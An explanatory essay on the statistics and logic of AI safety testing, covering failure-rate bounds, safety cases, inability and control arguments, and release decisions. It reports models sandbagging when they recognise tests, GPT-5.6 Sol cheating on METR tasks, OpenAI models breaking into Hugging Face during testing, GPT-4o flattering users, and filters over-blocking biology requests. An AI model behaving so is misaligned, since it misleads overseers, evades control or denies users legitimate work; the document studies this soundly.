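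*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7 per cent of prompt-model pairs produced no failure in three attempts, while a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. Collecting three answers each to 100 prompts is therefore a poor substitute for collecting one answer each to 300, because the smaller set may omit the few prompts that cause most failures.

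Three attempts can also be too few to show that a model handles the tested prompt itself safely. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied answers to each, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An automatic judge scored the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for about 63 per cent of requests even if every answer were harmless. Part of the increase could therefore be scoring error, though the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9 per cent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

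Developers' reports can leave it unclear whether they counted prompts or answers. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, though the rate per answer is closer to what users experience. Kaur's proposed reporting template would require developers to state which they counted.

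A clean result also means less if the developer has already used the same prompts to fix the model. Suppose the calculator fails on 37 × 43, the engineer corrects the circuit, and the calculator then passes all 520 sums. The second run shows that the correction works on that sum and broke none of the others, but it does not show that errors are rarer than 0.57 per cent among all multiplications, because the engineer has fitted the calculator to the sample. To show that, the calculator would have to pass 520 new sums.

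Red-teaming that adapts to the model's answers can provide far more evidence per trial than a fixed benchmark. Suppose a whole campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of risky models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is risky by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction at a risky rate of 0.1 per cent. Kaur chose these success rates to illustrate the principle, and nobody has measured them for a real procedure.

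The advantage disappears if the campaign also succeeds against acceptable models. If it succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones, the tester learns less from five failed campaigns than from one in the first example. A high attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that a test is good. The tester needs to know both rates, and can measure the rate for dangerous models by running the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference models but almost never report the result. If the model under test recognises the evaluation and holds back, the rate measured on the reference model will overstate how well the campaign works.

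Each campaign also counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different expert or a fresh approach. A shortened campaign, such as SecureBio's four days on Astra, is still one trial, but it is probably less likely to catch a risky model, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of safety.

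### From test prompts to real use

A bound of 0.57 per cent applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose a model is dangerous only in long conversations in Hindi, and every test prompt is a single question in English. The developer could run a million clean trials and lower the bound to three in a million while Hindi speakers encountered the dangerous behaviour every day. Kaur argues more generally that if harmful prompts are almost absent from the test but almost universal in use, the test bound can be arbitrarily low while the real harm rate is close to 100 per cent.

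The developer needs a linking assumption, a claim about how test prompts relate to users' prompts, to conclude anything about real use. The simplest is that both come from the same population. A weaker one is that no kind of request is more than, say, ten times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use can then be at most ten times the rate on the test, so a test rate of 0.57 per cent would mean at most 5.7 per cent in use. The developer needs separate evidence for whichever assumption it makes.

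Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On one measure of shared wording, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18, compared with only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same result. But the real queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks' designers meant to imitate attackers, so the prompts could still resemble real attacks. Checking that would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

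### Hazards that nobody tested

Even if test results perfectly predicted how a model behaves in use, they would cover only the dangers that testers looked for. A simple calculation with hypothetical figures shows how much risk the untested dangers can leave.

Suppose a release decision depends on ten independent hazards, and before testing, specialists put the probability that the model has each one at 2 per cent. The chance that it has at least one is then 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18.3 per cent. Testers run perfect tests for eight of the hazards and find nothing. The other two still have a probability of 2 per cent each, so the chance of at least one hazard is now 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 3.96 per cent. Further testing for the first eight cannot lower that figure, but a clean result on a perfect test for one of the remaining two would lower it to 2 per cent.

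The risk that remains after clean tests depends heavily on which hazards go untested. If specialists had given the two untested hazards a probability of 10 per cent each, a 19 per cent risk would remain after eight perfect tests came back clean. That is more than the total risk in the first version of the example before any testing. Developers have reason to expect untested hazards to have higher probabilities, since a hazard may go untested precisely because it is new, poorly understood or expensive to study.

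Real tests are also imperfect. If each of the eight tests catches its hazard only 90 per cent of the time, the 3.96 per cent in the first version rises to 5.5 per cent. Most of that comes from the two hazards without a test, so spending money on tests for those two would be more useful than improving the other eight.

A developer can go below the floor if the hazards are related. If two of them depend on the same knowledge of chemistry, a clean capability test for one lowers the probability of the other. But the developer has to show that the connection exists. Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings on four agent benchmarks, which is a reason not to assume it. The calculation also covers only the ten listed hazards. Any unlisted hazard adds to the risk, and nobody has estimated its probability.

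### Estimating what has not turned up

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next trial will produce a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. It divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 14 types each occurred exactly once in 2,000 trials, the estimated chance is 14/2,000, or 0.7 per cent.

The share of trials whose type of failure occurred only once estimates how often the next trial will reveal a new type. If a tester removes one trial from the data, its type of failure would have been new only if no other trial shows it. A tester who repeats this for every trial will therefore count as new exactly those whose type occurred once.

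The simple version of this method does not work on a clean run. With no failures, no type of failure has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the rule of three still allows a harm rate of up to 3/*n*. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) avoids this problem by counting harmless behaviour as well. He treats software testing like an ecologist's survey of a rainforest, where the number of insect species caught only once indicates how many have not been caught at all. In his main example, a program called a fuzzer randomly alters image files and feeds them to software that reads images. The "species" is the path each file takes through the code, together with whether the software crashes.

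After 12 hours the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million files, and 447 paths had occurred only once. This put the chance that the next file would take a new path at about seven in a million. Since no file had yet crashed the software, a crash would have meant a new path, so its probability could be no higher than that. Twelve hours later the estimate had fallen to about eight in ten million. The numbers of paths seen once and seen twice also gave an estimate of how many paths existed. After a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, and no file had crashed the software.

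Böhme limits these claims to files that his fuzzer could have produced. The fuzzer also learns from earlier results, which breaks the assumption of independent draws. In one example, he used the first ten minutes of testing to predict that the share of program statements tested would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3 per cent because the fuzzer had reached new parts of the program. A red-teamer who discovers a new jailbreak can cause a similar jump.

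Language models have no ready equivalent of a path through the code. Testers could sort answers by topic or wording, but the upper bound would fail if a harmful answer fell into a group already full of harmless ones. Even with suitable types, testers need many trials. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee on the error of the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any mixture of types. For 2,000 independent trials and 95 per cent confidence, the guaranteed margin is about 11 percentage points, far larger than the estimate of 0.7 per cent. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but guaranteeing a margin of 0.7 points by this formula takes about 520,000 trials.

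The classic method also assumes that testers fix the number of trials beforehand. In practice they may stop when the results look good, which favours lucky runs. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimator that stays valid whenever testers stop. Another extension, *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), also counts situations that appeared in the data too rarely to support a reliable judgment. In the coverage table, these would be the cells with only one or two trials.

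In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from prompts instead of types of failure. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. That probability can be well above zero even for a prompt that has never produced the behaviour. They then measure how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to a larger set of prompts.

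Suppose, for example, that the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The probability would then be about 0.2 per cent for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 prompts without seeing the behaviour would still have reason to expect it after release.

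In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Claude models were to give a specific harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce that sentence. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low, making the model look safer than it was, in 34 per cent of cases, against 72 per cent for a simpler method. In a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key term, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases.

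A tenfold error is tolerable for noticing a problem early but rather large for deciding on a release. Each forecast is also based on only the ten highest probabilities in the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the evaluation, while the largest services handle billions of queries a day.

Measuring such small probabilities takes many answers per prompt, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the altered model produces harm half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely from the original, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers. The method needs access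 to the model's internals, and it reduces the number of answers needed to measure a known prompt but doesn't find the prompts that nobody tried. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise rate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for similar prompts.

All these estimates depend on future prompts resembling the sample, but attackers have no reason to write prompts that do. The 0.7 per cent in the Good-Turing example is the chance that a random trial reveals a new type of failure. Someone who searches for one deliberately may find it in an afternoon and post it online, after which it is no longer rare. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they study attackers who do not adapt.

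The estimates also leave out severity. The 14 types of failure seen once could all be rude replies, and the next type found could be a working plan for an attack on a power grid. A developer can estimate severe failures separately, but then has fewer examples to work from, and often none.

### Very high reliability

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of clean test results long before AI developers did, because aircraft software may be required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate this by testing. A system with a 10<sup>−9</sup> probability of failing during a ten-hour flight runs for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would therefore take more than a million years on average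 with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Finding and fixing errors during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers removed errors from a program one by one. On that trend, the program would reach the reliability target after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years.

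Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours of perfect operation should give even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours without failing. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion. By the same reasoning, an observer who saw 520 clean answers would give even odds that the next 520 would also be clean.

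A stronger conclusion requires stronger prior beliefs, and Littlewood and Strigini considered where these could come from, including the developer's record. If an observer with no prior opinion sees a method succeed *n* times out of *n*, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe products in a row, the probability that the sixth is safe is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, assuming it is the same sort of product. Combining a good record with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but far too little to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

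Butler and Finelli show that statistical testing can't establish the figure in any practical time. Littlewood and Strigini accept that and add that the other usual sources of evidence, including mathematical proofs and good design practice, weren't enough to establish it either. Neither paper argues that highly reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. Engineers knew this from long use of many copies.

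Butler and Finelli note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. AI developers have a similar advantage over aircraft engineers because they can put thousands of prompts to copies of a model at once, so whether they can run 92,097 trials depends on their computing budget. But Butler and Finelli also point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An expert who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 1,500 hours to judge those trials. An automatic judge is faster but makes mistakes, which become serious when they are more common than the harm itself.

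Littlewood and Strigini's preferred solution was to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, about 30,000 independent clean trials could support that figure. If a plant needed more safety than that, its designers had to add separate protection.

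## From failed test tasks to a claim of inability

A developer that could show a model was unable to cause a harm would not need to estimate how often the model causes it. The calculator engineer doesn't have to sample square roots if the calculator has no square-root function. An AI model comes with no list of functions, so testers give it tasks and reason from the ones it fails. They make an inability argument if they conclude from these failures that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm.

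Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the argument its standard form. They presented it as one possible part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues explain in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), so a missing test counts against the developer. Slightly simplified, the inability argument runs as follows:

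1. The testers have identified every realistic way in which someone using the model, or the model acting alone, could cause the harm.
2. Each of those ways requires success at certain proxy tasks.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks.
4. The testers drew out the model's full ability, so it fails because it cannot do the tasks.
5. The model will remain unable to do them for as long as it is deployed.
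6. Therefore, the model cannot cause the harm during that time.

A proxy task is a test task that stands in for a harmful activity that nobody can safely test. Clymer and colleagues give two examples. To judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon, testers might check whether it answers more than half of a set of relevant questions correctly. To judge whether it could earn money and copy itself across the internet, they might check whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs.

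The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. Testers observe only the failures directly, so they need separate evidence for everything else.

### A cyber example, from harm to result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. In its example, a technical non-expert uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid, by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in the infrastructure's software. The model counts as dangerous if it raises this person to the next level of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

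Testers can't attack a real power grid, so they use capture-the-flag challenges. Someone hides a piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the contestant has to break in to find it. One set of challenges tests finding vulnerabilities and another tests exploiting them. To set the threshold, testers also need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search.

The template contains no results, so suppose that non-experts solve 10 of 100 challenges without the model and 15 with it, while apprentices solve 40 without it. Testers also run the model as an agent with hacking tools, because a skilled attacker could do the same, and the agent solves 12. Since 15 and 12 are both far below 40, the developer concludes that the model cannot turn a non-expert into an apprentice, and therefore that it does not make this kind of attack on infrastructure more likely.

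That conclusion could be wrong even if every score is correct. The attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, which requires no software vulnerability. The challenges might depend on puzzle-solving tricks that are useless against a power grid. The testers might have given the agent poor instructions. Or someone might publish better agent software a month after release that lets the same model solve 45 challenges.

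Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false, and suggest that later versions assign probabilities to the claims. Small doubts about the five premises would then add up, as they did for the 20 conclusions behind a release. However, the model might be unable to cause the harm even if a premise is false.

### Missed scenarios

No developer can list every possible attack, so Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. The list is then complete enough if it contains the easiest routes to the harm. But this assumes that the order of difficulty is the same for models as for people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes AI capabilities as uneven relative to human ones, so a model might fail at a task a student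 could do and succeed at one that usually takes an expert.

Even the list of known attacks may have gaps, because governments keep some methods secret. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers can also combine models, using one for ideas and another for the details, while testers usually assess each model alone.

For attacks of a kind nobody has seen before, the template relies on monitoring after release and withdrawing the model if necessary, rather than on showing inability in advance. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could occur faster than the developer can respond, and that the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw its product. If the developer has published the weights, it can't withdraw the copies that others have downloaded.

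Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will miss some strategies. They ask the developer to show that its testers are "sufficiently competitive" with the people who might misuse the model. This standard is more realistic than requiring a complete list of strategies, but it is still demanding, because a small team has a few weeks to match the efforts of all the model's users over many months.

### Tasks that rule a danger out and tasks that rule it in

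The objection that proxy tasks are arbitrary is strong against a score averaged over loosely related tasks. Somebody else would have chosen a different 100 challenges, and it is unclear why failing at puzzles is evidence about power grids. The objection is much weaker when the harm requires the test task and the task is easier than the harm. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw in a large, well-protected program, and the model can't find flaws that testers have planted in short, simple ones. Other testers might have written different short programs, but the failure would still be good evidence that the model can't carry out the attack.

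A model that finds a planted flaw may be unable to do anything else the attack requires, so success at such a task proves little. To show that the danger exists, testers need a task at least as hard as causing the harm, such as a complete attack on a realistic copy of the network. Failure at that task is weak evidence of safety, since the model might still manage an easier attack. The table assumes that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

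| Proxy task | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Required for the harm, and easier than it | Rules this route to the harm out | Leaves the question open |
| At least as hard as the harm | Leaves the question open | Rules the danger in |

It is hard to know whether a task is required. Suppose the calculator engineer claims that a calculator can't work out the area of a room because its multiplication key is broken. A patient user can get the same answer by adding repeatedly, so the key isn't required. In a biological example from the Frontier Model Forum, experts agree that thinking up new threats is one bottleneck, but a model that fails at this may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

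A similar doubt applies to tests of whether AI can automate AI research. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If AI research requires good new evaluations, those models could not have done all of it alone, but they could still have made it much faster while people designed the evaluations.

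Very hard benchmarks have the opposite weakness. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12 per cent on its test of professional work in 11 fields. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. A benchmark that leaves this much room for improvement is useful for tracking progress, but a model that fails at a long professional assignment may still be able to do the simpler tasks that a particular harm requires.

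Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that such tasks greatly overstate what models can do in practice. If so, success at a tidy proxy task is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, but failure is still as informative, because a model that can't do the tidy version will rarely be able to do the messy one.

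Developers also have a commercial reason to choose tasks that their model performs badly on. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

### Weak elicitation

Clymer and colleagues consider fine-tuning on human demonstrations the best way to check that a failure reflects inability. Testers solve the proxy tasks themselves, train the model on their solutions and test it again. If it still fails, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the tasks, at least by the demonstrated method. But the training can go wrong if the examples are too few or too similar. The model may also be able to solve the tasks in a way the testers didn't think of.

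The amount of elicitation needed depends on the attacker in the scenario. For a novice, testers may need only the prompts and tools a novice could find. For a government's hackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little gain. Even then, a government might fine-tune the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities the testers have never seen.

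The software around a model can greatly affect its test score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral software and 99.9 per cent with a specialised software layer, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. If the benchmark had measured a dangerous ability with a threshold of 80 per cent, testers who used only the neutral software would have wrongly concluded that the model could not reach it.

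Safeguards can also hide an ability. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When the three fields in which the filters were active are excluded, Astra moves from third place to first. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep less restricted versions of their models for testing to avoid this problem. Models that recognise a test may also perform worse in it than in real use, which further weakens the inference from failure to inability.

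### A test suite at its ceiling

An argument that a model lacks a capability needs tasks that the model fails, and a suite may no longer contain any. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR runs the model on many tasks, fits a curve to its success rate at different lengths and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. An estimate near the top of the suite's range of task lengths therefore depends on a few very long tasks.

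The January 2026 version of METR's suite had 228 tasks. Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, METR calculated that correcting for errors in the human times might lower the strongest models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, but it could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60 per cent.

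Seven months before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could still use the suite to argue that a model lacked a capability. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at two hours and 42 minutes, with an upper limit just under six hours. METR relied partly on this estimate when it judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor, both for automating AI research and for copying itself and operating outside human control.

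When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's estimated time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours.

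METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring what a model achieves within the rules, but it can make a claim of inability look stronger than it is, because a model that copies an answer might have been able to work it out. Excluding those runs avoids that mistake, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

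METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had provided and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on a comparison with other models, and part of the evidence came from the model's developer.

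METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Even so, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### A null result in the laboratory

Human uplift trials can also cover physical tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

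Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. This does not show that the models were no help, because nine completions are too few for a useful comparison. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for completion rates of about 40 and 19 per cent. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds.

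Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. People with the models were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

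The trial is good evidence that these models were below a developer's threshold if the smallest increase in success at such tasks that it considers unacceptable is fivefold, but it is inconclusive if a doubling would be unacceptable. Some participants succeeded without any model, so the developer has to argue about how much a model adds, not whether novices can do the work at all.

Elicitation was also modest. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models tested were also more than a year old by late 2026.

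### How long the claim lasts

A model can become more dangerous after release without any change by its developer, because users build better tools and find better prompts. The model must therefore be far enough below the threshold to stay there as tools improve. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring this margin of safety with easier versions of the dangerous task. In the invented cyber example, the agent solved 12 challenges and the threshold was 40. If a year of better software usually added about 15 solved challenges, the claim could reasonably last a year, but if it usually added 30, the developer would have to test again much sooner.

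Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with an explicit margin, which allows for one year of improvements in prompting and agent software, and for further training with more than a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. The developer has to write a new safety case once either allowance has run out. This works if the developer controls access to the model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can continue training a copy, and the claim of inability has to hold for every model that results.

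The method dates from 2024. That year, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers justified the safety of their models largely by claiming inability. Clymer and colleagues expected this to change. They rated the argument as potentially strong but unsuitable for much more capable models, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

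By 2026, leading models could pass many of the easier proxy tasks. Hong and colleagues note that models already outperform experts on biology benchmarks, so requiring a model to answer half of a set of questions correctly would probably no longer rule anything out. After the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic could dispute how much the model's hacking ability would help an attacker, but not that the model had it.

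Claims that AI cannot dramatically accelerate AI research have also become harder to defend. In September 2026, METR used five tasks over ten business days to test whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, a lower bar than fully automating it. Two months later, Newsroom America reports, a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

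A developer that can no longer claim inability may argue instead that its safeguards prevent the harm. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument and give it nearly the same premises as an inability argument. Testers look for ways around the safeguards, try them and, if they fail, infer that users will fail too. A missed scenario or a half-hearted attempt therefore undermines both arguments in the same way.

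## Releasing a model when the evidence has gaps

A developer deciding whether to release a model will usually lack some of the evidence, whether it argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that safeguards prevent its misuse. It can ignore the gap, leave a safety margin, assume that the model has the dangerous ability, release the model in stages or withhold it. The calculator engineer has the same choices if she has never tested division with a weak battery. She can sell the calculator anyway, tell buyers to replace the battery early, make the division key switch off when the battery runs low, supply one school first or hold back the batch.

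### Ways of acting on a gap

Ignoring a gap in the evidence adds no work or expense before release, but it is reasonable only if no result of the missing test could have changed the decision, or if any harm would be small and easy to reverse. Otherwise, the developer is acting as if the model had passed a test that was never run.

A developer with a safety margin acts before the measured risk reaches the level it considers unacceptable. In the invented hacking example, where 40 solved challenges marked the danger level, the developer might require stronger safeguards once a model solves 25. The margin allows for measurement errors and for better tools that users build later. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for such a margin. But a developer that never tested hacking has no score to compare with the 25. Margins also lead to unnecessary restrictions when the model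 is safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a wider margin against jailbreaks that the company kept temporarily while it worked to make its filters flag fewer harmless requests.

When a developer has identified a risk but could not measure it well enough, it can make a precautionary assumption that the model has the dangerous ability and add the safeguards that ability would require. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out through testing that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards.

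Much of the burden of restricting a model falls on legitimate users. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 per cent. The model still blocked virology and toxicology work that could also help an attacker. Most of the earlier blocks had therefore probably stopped work that Anthropic was willing to allow. The more harm a bad release would do compared with a needless restriction, the more legitimate work it is worth blocking to avoid that release.

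A precautionary assumption doesn't protect against a risk that nobody listed. A biology filter, for example, won't stop a model from manipulating its users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 companies and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A developer can at least state openly that it considers its list of risks long enough, so that reviewers can challenge the claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as one of the eight claims behind the company's assessment of misalignment.

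A staged release can reveal unlisted risks, because early users do things that testers didn't plan. Medicines regulators do something similar when they approve a drug early and require further trials. However, this works only if the problem occurs during the first stage and someone notices it. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a first stage of 100,000 conversations has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of producing it. Developers also tend to choose early users they trust, who are the least likely to search for a jailbreak.

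Withholding a model prevents all the harm its release would have caused, including harm from unlisted risks. But users lose its benefits, and the developer learns nothing from wider use. Withholding the model also doesn't remove the risks of developing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, who argued that a capable misaligned model would cause harm during training or internal tests, before any public release.

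### GPT-4o and the missing test for flattery

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

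Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding and conversation, and checked whether malicious users could get harmful help from it. In-house experts talked to the model, and a small group of ordinary users tried it. The scores were generally good and the users liked it. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some experts reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the model.

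The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of bad behaviour could affect many of them.

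The trial with ordinary users was a small staged release, and it gave a misleading result because it measured how much people liked the answers, which flattery tends to increase. A larger trial with the same measure would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The company afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches if experts' impressions suggest behavioural problems, even when user trials look good.

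### Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access

Anthropic had strong evidence that Claude Mythos Preview posed a danger. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model for hacking, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. Anthropic had been worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before staff could use an early version widely, the first time it had held such a review.

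The evidence on some other dangers was less certain. Anthropic judged that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even if everyone could use the model, but "with substantial uncertainty". It also concluded, with less confidence than for any previous model, that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, defined as compressing two years of progress into one.

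In April 2026 Anthropic gave only partners that maintain important software access to a model, and only for cybersecurity, though its safety policy did not require this restriction. Because so few people would have access, some tests became less relevant, and Anthropic moved its evaluations of ordinary conversation to an appendix. In the coverage table, this removes columns instead of filling empty cells. That is legitimate while access stays restricted, but the columns apply again if the developer opens the model to everyone.

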